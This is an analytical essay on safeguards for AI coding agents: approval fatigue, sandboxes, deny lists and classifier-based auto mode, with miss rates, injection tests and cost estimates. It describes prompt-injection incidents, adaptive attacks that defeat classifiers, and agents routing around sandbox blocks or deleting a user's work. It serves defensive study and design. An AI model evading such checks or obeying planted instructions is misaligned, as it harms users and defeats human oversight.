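The 93% approval rate that Chen and Lin cite comes from a March 2026 Anthropic post. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, reports a rate of 97% and presents it as a sign that many users approve by reflex. Neither post describes its sample, so the difference is not evidence that users became less careful.

Even an exact approval rate could not separate careful users from careless ones. Let *h* be the share of requests that are dangerous, *c* the share of dangerous requests that the user refuses, and *r* the share of harmless requests that the user refuses for other reasons, such as disliking the agent's approach. Then

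approval rate = 1 − *hc* − (1 − *h*)*r*.

If most requests are harmless, the approval rate depends almost entirely on how users treat the harmless ones. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous and users refuse 3% of the harmless ones. A user who catches every dangerous request approves 96.9% of all requests, and a user who catches none approves 97.0%.

Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of Claude's plans and 3% of individual permission requests, so they do push back when they have a reason to. But the comparison doesn't show whether they read the commands, because a plan gives them much more to disagree with than a command that runs the tests.

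The better evidence is an experiment that estimates *c* directly. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. Once per session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

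Approval fatigue would produce this decline, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. The testers had no code of their own at risk, which could have made them less careful than developers at work, though they knew that someone was evaluating them. The company that ran the study was also about to make auto mode the default. Despite these limitations, 17% is low for people who had seen few prompts, so showing fewer prompts would probably not be enough to make reviewers reliable.

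Users also turn off the prompts. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have used that mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with `python` to run outside the sandbox, which amounts to allowing almost anything.

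### Who looks closely at a request?

Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, November 2026). They recruited through social media and referrals, mainly on LinkedIn, and through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. They discarded almost two-thirds of the 583 submissions they received, mostly because the respondents had finished too quickly to have answered carefully.

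Respondents rated how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review, and 64% often did so for at least one type. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

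Surprisingly, 70% (103 of 147) of developers who knew of a security or privacy incident involving agents, or of a practice that worried them, often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% (20 of 46) of those who knew of none. Wu and colleagues questioned everyone only once, so their survey cannot show whether the knowledge or the habit came first, or that knowing about the risks makes people careless. Heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more requests. But after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents, and for where they were recruited, the odds of this habit were still 2.8 times as high in the informed group (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 5.8). Workload, the type of project and other things the survey did not measure could still explain the difference.

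Approving a command without close review is sometimes reasonable. A developer who has seen the same test command 40 times has little reason to study it again. Some respondents may also watch the agent's output and interrupt it when something goes wrong, as 57% said they did. That could protect them reasonably well against a slow mistake, but not against a command that deletes a database in a second.

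In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied what makes developers check permission requests more carefully. They interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. Some were more careful at work than on personal projects, but a third had become less careful over time, and a fifth approved requests by default. One interviewee complained that reviewing everything defeats the purpose of a fast tool when "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

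These habits sensibly direct attention to the riskiest requests, but they depend on the request looking risky. `npm test` looks the same whether or not a faulty test is about to delete a folder. Three interviewees also said they pay less attention when the agent works in a controlled environment. That is reasonable for a local deletion that the sandbox would stop, but less so for a command that changes a remote service through an approved connection. The answers are self-reports from volunteers, many of them contacts of the researchers or members of online forums, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

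### Do rules written in advance help?

If people review badly under pressure, they might do better by setting rules beforehand. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this in August 2026 with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as answering email and booking a ride to the airport. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

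Participants in one group approved or refused every action. In a second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant, including all seven overreaching ones. Participants in a third group first chose a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| Group | People | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Time per person |
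|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| Model referred some actions | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| Wrote their own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote their own rules saw fewer prompts than those who approved everything, but they blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). They did not reliably save time once the time spent writing rules was included. The difference in blocking between the rule writers and the group with a model was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

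Participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision until a prompt appeared. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 at the prompt. Fatigue probably does not explain the gap, since these participants saw fewer prompts than the people who approved every action. Yan could not determine the cause. The groups differed in several ways, and this group saw prompts only for the categories they had set to "ask".

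The simulation put nobody's money or data at risk, and its four categories were much broader than a rule for one command. A developer who writes an ask rule for Terraform's "destroy" command has a clearer idea of what is at stake. Still, the study is a reason to use ask rules sparingly on a deny list. If a developer can't think of a case where the agent should run a command, a deny rule lets them decide in advance instead of at a prompt, when they may be tired or in a hurry.

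### When the sandbox gets in the way

Users on Cursor's forum have complained that the sandbox blocked ordinary work. In *Allow list disappears unless you choose sandbox*, JenC wanted to keep the allow list but bypass the sandbox "because so many things fail there which wastes time". The agent often wrote Python scripts to edit files, with the explanation that sandbox mode restricted it from editing them directly.

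JenC also described temporarily losing a file that had taken hours to write. According to the agent, the sandbox blocked part of a Git command that sets unfinished work aside. The command had already moved the file, and the agent then deleted the incomplete result as clean-up. JenC recovered the file by having the agent replay the conversation. The only evidence for this explanation is the agent's account, but such a failure is plausible. Unlike a deny list, which refuses a command before it starts, a sandbox can stop one halfway through and leave the project in an unexpected state.

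In *No option to use allowlist without sandbox*, a thread about a January 2026 version of Cursor, a Windows user described a similar routine. The agent would try a command in the sandbox, fail, and then ask for permission to run it outside, so the user had to wait for the failed attempt and still answer the prompt. Another person in the thread could not use the sandbox because their project needed packages from private servers, and they did not want to give Cursor the credentials.

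People with a working sandbox have little reason to post about it, so these complaints don't indicate how common such failures are. Cursor has also improved how its agent handles blocked commands, as Haugland described, although JenC was using a later version than the Windows user. Developers can usually fix a blocked command by adding the folder or site it needs to the configuration. Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring and anything that needs network or host access breaks the isolation. It wrote this while introducing auto mode as an alternative, five months after promoting the sandbox as a way to reduce interruptions. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a sandbox reduces prompts but adds configuration work.

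Sandboxing often takes more work on Windows. Users may have to install a Linux environment and get their project working in it before they can use the sandbox in Claude Code or Cursor. Codex avoids that step, but its setup needs administrator rights, which employees may not have on a company computer.

A container usually takes the most work to adopt. Someone has to build an image with the right compilers, language versions and test databases, choose which folders to share, and arrange access to private packages. They also have to update the image whenever the project's tools change. A team that already develops in containers has done most of this work, while a team with an old project and undocumented dependencies may need days. Anthropic presented its lighter sandbox partly as a way to avoid "the overhead of spinning up and managing a container".

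### A second model in the user's place

Classifier review removes most permission prompts with much less configuration. In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier judges most actions other than reading files and editing project files, including shell commands that no remaining allow rule covers.

Anthropic built the classifier in two stages. In the first, a model gives a single yes-or-no answer and is told to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, the model reviews the same information again, reasoning step by step. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. The agent therefore cannot argue for a bad action, and instructions planted in a web page do not reach the classifier directly. But the classifier sometimes lacks context. If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier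 cannot tell whether the agent looked the name up or invented it.

In tests published in March 2026, the complete system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees. It missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for overeager actions could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

The first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions but missed only 6.6% of the overeager ones and 1.8% of the thefts. To reduce friction, Anthropic added a second stage, which avoided about 810 false blocks in 10,000 actions but let more of the dangerous actions through.

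Even a 0.4% error rate adds up. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block in a session of 200 reviewed actions is

1 − 0.996²⁰⁰ ≈ 55%.

A refusal normally leads only to a retry, because auto mode sends it back to the agent with a reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the block. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and turns to the user, or ends the process if it is running without an interface. This is a compromise between interrupting the user at the first refusal and letting the agent try indefinitely. A limit matters because repeated attempts raise the chance that one gets through. If each of three attempts at the same harmful result had a separate 17% chance, at least one would succeed 43% of the time, though real attempts are not independent and most agents won't keep trying.

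In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. In one case, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force push. Anthropic has not found a change to the instructions that fixes this without unacceptable drawbacks, and it advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode on high-stakes infrastructure.

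### Newer results for classifiers

In the experiment with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six of the 116 that it missed, so adding their review would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%. Developers who know the project might catch more.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of manual approval sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. This comparison supports auto mode but doesn't prove that it caused the difference, because users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and the sample contained only flagged sessions.

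Outside companies have tested the classifier too. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked it with synthetic cases, and its miss rate on those cases fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. In a prompt-injection test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, no attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Only 0.09% succeeded with the permission checks off, so the models' own resistance explains most of that result. In the same test, 5.83% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's version of classifier review, and 19.03% with full access.

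Codex instead keeps the agent inside the same sandbox, and its classifier replaces the user only when an action needs to cross the boundary, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. Of the 720 such actions in the snapshot described earlier, the classifier approved 713 and refused seven. The agent found another way in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in three. *Auto-review* therefore reports that sessions stop for approval roughly 200 times less often than with manual review. This arrangement is safer than a classifier alone because the sandbox still limits the actions that never reach the classifier. OpenAI warns that its red teams misled the classifier into approving some commands, and that users should not treat it as a guarantee.

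Researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich got a much less favourable result when they tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, such as cleaning up branches or cancelling jobs. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode let through 115 of the 142 actions it should have blocked, and blocked 22 of the 111 it should have allowed.

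| Test | Missed | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real overeager actions | 17% | – |
| Anthropic, synthetic data theft | 5.7% | – |
| Anthropic, ordinary actions | – | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, clearly dangerous commands | 11% | – |
| Apollo Research, after the improvements | 7% | – |
| OpenAI, synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% | – |
| OpenAI, synthetic prompt injection | 0.7% | – |
| Hong Kong and Zurich, ambiguous requests | 81% | 19.8% |

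The gap between 11% and 81% is probably due mainly to the choice of cases. A classifier can recognise an obviously destructive command fairly reliably, but in the ambiguous scenarios it must work out what the user authorised, which is the weakness Anthropic reported. The 81% also covers the whole system, so it may include actions that auto mode allows without running the classifier. It applies to an older model, and a 2026 user should not expect four in five dangerous actions to go through. But it is a good reason to write precise requests. For example, "Delete the local branches that I have already merged" makes it much clearer what the user has authorised than "clean up old branches".

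A classifier that judges only the text of a command has the same problem as a deny list, because the text may not show what the command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard clean-up command that deletes old build output in one project and the source code in another, depending on a file the command reads. The paper's system, Caper, first runs the command in a container, records which files it changes and which connections it attempts, and gives a summary to a reviewing model. If the model rejects the command, Caper restores the container to its state before the run.

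To test it, the researchers hid destructive behaviour in the tools of 102 tasks and paired each task with a harmless twin that used the same request and command. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks with Caper, compared with at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems, including auto mode. Caper wrongly blocked 1.0% of the harmless twins. It reduced both misses and false blocks because the reviewer could see what the command had done. But Caper cannot undo a change to a remote service, so the researchers disabled the network. The project also has to run in a container, which brings back the set-up work that classifier review otherwise avoids.

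## Which isolation fits which task?

A developer might use the same coding agent to rename functions, review a stranger's patch and fix failing tests overnight. The threats differ so much between these tasks that it makes sense to choose the protection for each one. Six questions are enough to decide most cases. They work best in this order because an early answer can make a later question unnecessary.

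1. *Could an outsider have written anything the agent will read?* If not, accidents are the main threat, and a short deny list and good backups deal with the most common ones. Strictly speaking, the answer is almost always yes, because test output includes text from dependencies. But if the developer already runs the same pinned dependencies by hand, the agent adds little to that risk.
2. *Can someone inspect all of it first?* The inspection has to cover the text that the model receives, including parts that a browser hides. A person can do this for a short patch but not for a web search.
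3. *Who can change it after the inspection?* A commit stays as it was when the reviewer read it, but a web page or a remote tool may not.
4. *Is anyone watching?* A person can prevent an action only by refusing it before it runs, and reviewers miss a lot. If strangers can write to the agent's sources, a watching developer is a reason to accept a lighter sandbox but not to go without one.
5. *What secrets and systems can the agent reach?* The answer determines the blast radius, which is often cheaper to shrink than to guard. For cloud keys that an agent can see, Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, recommends non-production accounts with strict spending limits.
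6. *What would a sandbox cost here?* For an ordinary web project on a Mac it may cost a few minutes. For an old project on Windows that depends on private package servers, it may cost days.

The inconvenience of isolation is the last thing to consider because a developer who starts with it is comparing a recent annoyance with an attack they have never seen.

### When a sandbox pays for itself

Let *p* be the yearly chance of harm without a sandbox, *e* the share of that harm the sandbox would prevent, *D* the damage, and *F* the friction the sandbox adds in a year, expressed in money. The sandbox pays when

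*p* × *e* × *D* > *F*.

Suppose the harm would cost $100,000, the sandbox would prevent 80% of it, and the friction comes to $4,000, or 40 hours at $100 an hour. (All these values are invented.) The sandbox breaks even at a yearly chance of

*p* = *F* / (*eD*) = 4,000 / (0.8 × 100,000) = 5%.

The two developers in the earlier exposure example are far from this line, on opposite sides. The sandbox would save an average of about $100 a year for the developer whose agent reads 1,250 items a year and has a 0.1% chance of being hijacked. It would save about $31,000 for the developer whose agent reads 500,000 items and has a 39% chance. Both figures assume that every hijack does the full damage, which favours the sandbox. The $31,000 figure also depends on an invented share of hostile items. With the share that Khodayari and colleagues measured on the public web, the second developer's chance of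 a hijack drops to about 4% and the saving to $3,200, slightly less than the cost of the friction.

Accidents need a separate term in the estimate because a sandbox prevents a smaller share of them than of attacks. If it stops 30% of accidents, and the developer has a 6% yearly chance of one that costs $20,000, it saves another $360 a year on average. For the light reader, that is more than the saving on attacks, but the total is still far below $4,000. At this level of risk, a deny list that takes ten minutes to write can easily save more than it costs.

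Changing the damage moves the break-even point in proportion.

| Damage | Break-even yearly chance | Light reader (0.1%) | Heavy reader (39%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 50% | Does not pay | Does not pay |
| $100,000 | 5% | Does not pay | Pays |
| $1 million | 0.5% | Does not pay | Pays |
| $10 million | 0.05% | Pays | Pays |

A hobby project with no secrets belongs in the top row, and even heavy reading might not justify the trouble of a sandbox. A developer whose laptop holds the signing keys for a widely used product should use a sandbox even for light reading.

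The average loss understates how much a company should pay to avoid a loss that could close it. One standard correction values money by its logarithm, so that each halving of a company's funds counts as an equal loss. Suppose a company has $1 million and a 0.5% chance of losing $950,000. The average loss is $4,750, but on the logarithmic scale the company should pay up to about $14,900 to remove the risk. A company with $100 million should pay only up to about $4,770 to remove the same risk, because it would survive the loss.

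Uncertainty about *p* is another reason to allow a margin. Suppose a developer thinks the yearly chance is equally likely to be 0.1% or 5%. The average is 2.55%, so with $1 million at stake the sandbox is well worth its cost, though it wouldn't be at 0.1%. Nobody has good data on rare losses, so the plausible range is often this wide. A margin also makes sense because a developer can relax excess protection the next year, but a company can't undo the loss of its customers' data.

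### Six cases

| Task | What decides it | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Attended work on one's own code | Apart from pinned dependencies, no outsider wrote the content | Short deny list and frequent commits; a sandbox too if the project runs in it without trouble |
| A colleague's branch | Few people can write to it, and the developer can read the changes | The same, after reading the changes |
| A fix that needs web search | Nobody can inspect the pages in advance, and their owners can change them | Sandbox with a short list of permitted sites, plus deny rules for secrets |
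| Review of a stranger's pull request | The author may have written it for this agent, and testing it runs their code | Container, virtual machine or cloud session with no valuable credentials and little or no network access |
| Unattended overnight run | Nobody can answer a prompt or interrupt a mistake | The whole agent inside a boundary, with deny rules and narrow credentials |
| Build-server agent that reads public issues | Anyone can write to it at any time, and the server may hold publishing credentials | Disposable machine without secrets; a separate job publishes after a person approves |

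A colleague's branch is safe enough to treat like the developer's own code only if the developer first reads the instruction files, the agent's settings and any new dependencies, since these affect the agent. If the branch adds a package that nobody on the team has used, it includes strangers' code, and the developer should run the tests in a sandbox.

In Claude Code, the tool that fetches web pages runs outside the shell sandbox. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* says that permission rules control which sites that tool can visit, so a developer who wants the agent to search the web needs those rules as well as the sandbox's network list. If the question is self-contained, it is simpler to search in a separate session that has no access to the project. The developer then reads the answer and passes on the useful part.

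Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, which pairs common goals with the isolation each needs, looks too lenient for the pull request. It lists no isolation for someone who reviews every action in Manual mode, and it names unfamiliar code as a suitable use of that mode. That is reasonable while the agent only reads. But once the developer approves `npm test`, the stranger's program runs with the developer's rights, and the permission prompt doesn't show what that program does.

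For overnight work in the mode that skips permission checks, Anthropic requires a container, a virtual machine or a sandbox around the whole Claude Code process. In auto mode, it considers isolation useful but optional. It says the shell sandbox alone is not enough for a fully unattended run in either mode.

Auto mode gives less protection when no one is present. If a run had no interface, the system Anthropic described in March 2026 ended it after repeated blocks. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the system now refuses only the blocked actions and lets the run continue. An agent can therefore keep looking all night for a permitted way around a block, so an unattended session should have an outer boundary in auto mode too.

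That boundary takes care to configure. To run Claude Code inside Anthropic's standalone sandbox program, the user has to make the project, a temporary folder and Claude Code's own configuration folder writable. A session that can write to the configuration folder could add a hook or permission rule that takes effect outside the sandbox at the next launch. Anthropic tells users to block writes to the paths in that folder that would allow such changes. If the settings file is missing, the sandbox program still starts with its own strict defaults, so a successful start does not prove that it loaded the user's settings.

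For a build server that runs a fixed command, Anthropic suggests an exact allow list and a mode that refuses everything else, with no isolation beyond what the server provides. This works well when a team runs its own tests on its own code. It is a poor fit for an agent that handles public issues, because a stranger can influence the code the agent writes, and the allowed test command will then run that code.

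Software Mansion's *Security*, a chapter in the software company's guide to coding agents, summarises an incident of this kind from February 2026. An attacker's issue reached an automated workflow that had too much authority at Cline, which makes a coding agent. The attack spread through a poisoned cache and ended with a malicious package being published. Presumably the job that published the package also used that cache. If so, a container around the agent would not have been enough by itself, and the agent and the publishing job should share neither credentials nor writable storage.

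### When a session changes class

Suppose a developer starts a session to fix a date-formatting bug in their own code, with a deny list and no sandbox. For twenty minutes the agent reads only the project, then it searches the web for a library's error message. Anyone who wrote a page in the results could now have given the agent instructions, which hardly any outsider could have done before the search. The agent still has the developer's rights, and if it read an access token earlier, the token is still in the model's context.

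From that search on, the session needs the protection listed for web search. Claude Code applies the same principle in one narrow case. In auto mode, when the classifier approves a sandboxed command's connection to an address, the harness reuses that approval for later connections until new content enters the conversation. The classifier then checks the address again, according to Anthropic.

A developer can turn on the shell sandbox in the middle of a session, but it confines only the commands that start afterwards. A development server that the agent launched earlier keeps running without limits. The sandbox also doesn't remove secrets from the model's context. It is better to act before the first fetch. An ask rule that names the web tools makes Claude Code stop at that point, even in auto mode, so the developer can turn on the sandbox, move the search to another session or skip the page.

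A session remains unsafe after the agent has finished with the page, because the page's text is still in its context. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) defines a new session as one with a fresh context window. Starting one removes the text but not anything the agent saved to files, so a clean restart also requires a review of every file that changed after the fetch. The review is much easier if the developer commits their work just before the fetch.

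Meta also describes an agent whose permissions change within one session. It first browses the internet without access to internal systems, then loses the ability to communicate when it gains that access. This order protects secrets because the agent can no longer send out what it reads. But planted instructions can still make it damage those systems if it can write to them. For a coding agent, the change should also remove write access to anything the developer can't restore.

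### When to combine both protections

Two protections are worth combining when they fail for different reasons. In the earlier invented example, a short deny list stopped 76% of accidents. If a sandbox stops 30% of accidents and the two miss independently, together they stop

1 − 0.24 × 0.70 ≈ 83%.

The true figure is lower if the deny list and the sandbox mainly catch the same accidents, such as the deletion of a home directory, and higher if each catches what the other misses. Against an attacker who knows the list, the deny rules add almost no protection to the sandbox.

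A developer should combine a deny list with a sandbox when the agent can do something harmful that the sandbox has to permit, such as a forced push to the team's code server. The combination also helps if someone might weaken the sandbox during the session, since Anthropic says deny rules apply in every permission mode, including the one that skips checks. In a non-interactive run, Claude Code refuses any action that matches an ask rule, so the developer can use the same list for attended and overnight work.

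A request in the conversation is weaker than a deny rule. In auto mode, the classifier treats "don't push" as a reason to block a push. But it rereads the conversation at each check, and in a long session the harness may condense it and lose that message. Anthropic advises users who need a firm guarantee to write a deny rule.

A deny list adds little to a disposable cloud session that has no credentials and works on a copy of public code, because the worst outcome is that the developer throws the copy away.

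NVIDIA recommends that companies apply isolation in layers. The company first blocks access to sensitive files outside the project, and no user can override that block. Within the project, the agent can read and write freely, except for configuration files. Specific exceptions let it use what it needs elsewhere, such as a particular key, and everything else requires a person's approval each time. Codex's classifier review would fit this arrangement, since OpenAI describes it as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant".

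### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Two well-known rules are quicker to apply than the six questions. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns users against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, collect the data and send it out. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", sees no reliable way to filter out such instructions.

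Meta extended this idea in October 2025. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not work autonomously. A person or another reliable check has to approve its actions. Willison (2025) compared the two rules in *New prompt injection papers* and praised Meta's for covering changes of state. His own rule covers only data theft, but a hijacked agent can also delete or alter things.

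He soon found a problem, which he also raised as simonw in *New prompt injection papers*, a discussion thread about his post. Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrustworthy inputs and the ability to change state as safe, but it can do harm even without private data. For example, if a stranger's pull request contains a planted instruction to weaken a security check in the code, an agent that holds no secrets can still follow it, and a developer may later merge the change. Meta's post does warn that designs that follow the rule can still fail, and it presents the rule as a supplement to giving agents as little access as possible.

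Most of the choices in the table are consistent with both rules. A fix that needs web search has all three properties if it runs on an ordinary laptop, and so does a build-server agent that reads public issues and can publish packages. The remedy in both cases is to remove one of the properties. Work on the developer's own code has only [B] and [C], so Meta's rule permits it without approval prompts.

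That last result shows a gap in the Rule of Two, which Meta says does not cover agent mistakes. Meta's example of an agent with [B] and [C] is an internal coding agent that can change some production systems. Filters based on who wrote each piece of data keep untrusted text away from it, and people review what the filters wrongly exclude. This is a good design against prompt injection, but the agent could still delete a production database by mistake. Most of the documented harm has come from accidents, and a developer who relies on the rule alone has no protection against them. The questions about watching the agent and about which systems it can reach apply with or without an attacker.

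The rules also ignore the degree to which an agent has each property. An agent that reads five web pages counts as exposed, just like one that reads 500,000. This is right for a targeted attack, because one file can be enough. For untargeted attacks, it treats the light and heavy readers alike, although the heavy reader faced several hundred times the risk. If the agent needs all three properties, Meta's rule falls back on human approval. That looks like a weak replacement for removing a property, because Meta concedes that a user may confirm a warning blindly, and most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command.

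Software Mansion and Willison disagree about which property is easiest to remove from a coding agent. Software Mansion says removing private data is usually impossible, since the codebase itself is often private, and calls preventing outward communication "surprisingly impractical". Willison thinks outward communication is by far the easiest to restrict without making the system much less useful. The disagreement is partly about how much communication to block. A developer can cut most outward connections and keep the agent useful, as Codex does by default, but closing every channel is hard because an approved site or a link in the agent's reply can also carry data out. Cutting most connections and removing the most valuable credentials is usually more practical than trying to remove all private data or block all communication.

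### Should every session run in a sandbox?

Willison (2025), in *Living dangerously with Claude*, argues that the only credible answer to prompt injection is to run coding agents in a sandbox. He prefers one on somebody else's computer, where the worst outcome for the user is usually leaked source code. His argument is partly about productivity, since a sandbox can make an agent easier to use by making it reasonable to turn off permission prompts. With the prompts off in a fresh container, Claude Code took 40 minutes and three more messages from him to get a text-recognition model working on unfamiliar hardware.

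Codex shows that a default sandbox is workable. OpenAI describes its standard sandbox setting as the "default low-friction mode for local work", and the sandbox stays on unless users deliberately remove it. Most commands in the snapshot of Codex use at OpenAI did not require access outside it.

NVIDIA's red team argues that a sandbox makes command blocks largely redundant, because attackers often reach a forbidden tool through a permitted one, and limits in the operating system cover both. This is convincing when the threat is an attacker targeting local files. If the operating system blocks every process from writing to a start-up file, also denying specific commands that write to it adds very little.

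One argument against sandboxing is the daily upkeep, which Anthropic cited when it introduced auto mode. In August 2026 it made that mode, without a sandbox, the default on most plans. Anthropic reports that users at business customers that adopted auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests, though people who choose such a mode may already have been more active. Some developers also can't use a good sandbox yet. Scott Logic found in July 2026 that process sandboxes on Windows were experimental and didn't seem to work out of the box, and that moving a complex development set-up into containers may not be feasible.

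Anthropic's decision relies on the classifier and on the models' own resistance to injection. In the Trajectory Labs test, no attack succeeded against auto mode in 720 attempts per model, ten in each of 72 scenarios. If all 720 were independent, the result would rule out a success rate above about 0.4% with 95% confidence. If repeated runs of a scenario nearly always end the same way, there are effectively only 72 observations, and the limit is about 4%. The testers had also optimised their attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, not the models in the test.

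Attackers who can adapt usually do better. Willison describes a 2025 paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions that tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks. Most of the defences were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. The researchers got past most of them more than 90% of the time, and human attackers in a competition defeated them all. The paper did not test auto mode, but Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger published a working attack on it in August 2026, which succeeded in 60% to 80% of a handful of runs. That is too few runs to estimate the success rate reliably, but they show that it is above zero.

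Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval prompts. In an August 2026 post on the new default, he still worries that a project's ordinary instructions could lead an agent to use a malicious package. He doesn't see how a classifier could recognise such a package, and wants agents to work without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

Remote actions, such as deleting a shared branch, are a stronger objection to sandboxing everything, because more configuration does not prevent them. The underlying problem, according to OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), is that a valid credential may allow access without establishing which actions the agent is authorised to take. In an attack that Software Mansion also lists, a malicious issue in a public project led an agent to copy data from private projects into a public pull request. Every step used the connector's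 normal functions. An access token limited to the public project would have prevented the leak, but a sandbox around shell commands would not have.

This objection identifies a limit of sandboxes, but they remain just as useful against local harm. It also counts against NVIDIA's claim of redundancy. A company that sandboxes every session still needs narrow credentials and a few deny rules for remote commands that its credentials can't exclude. It can drop most of the rules about local files, except those that protect secrets and uncommitted work in the project.

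Whether to leave the sandbox on for light work depends on how often that work turns into something riskier. Suppose that $3,000 of the $4,000 friction cost is for set-up and upkeep, and the other $1,000 is for interruptions, or $4 for each of 250 sessions. A developer who already needs the sandbox for some tasks has paid the $3,000, so an extra session in it costs $4. In the exposure example, a session that reads 2,000 outside items has a 0.2% chance of a hijack, and the sandbox saves $160 on average. Forgetting to turn it on for one such session therefore costs as much as leaving it on unnecessarily for 40 others.

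On those numbers, the sandbox should stay on if more than about one in 40 light sessions turns into heavy reading before the developer reacts. That could easily happen, because agents decide when to search the web. On a Windows machine where failed commands and extra prompts cost $40 a session, the threshold rises to about one in four. There the developer would do better to keep a deny list for ordinary work, with an ask rule on the web tools, and run risky tasks in a cloud session.
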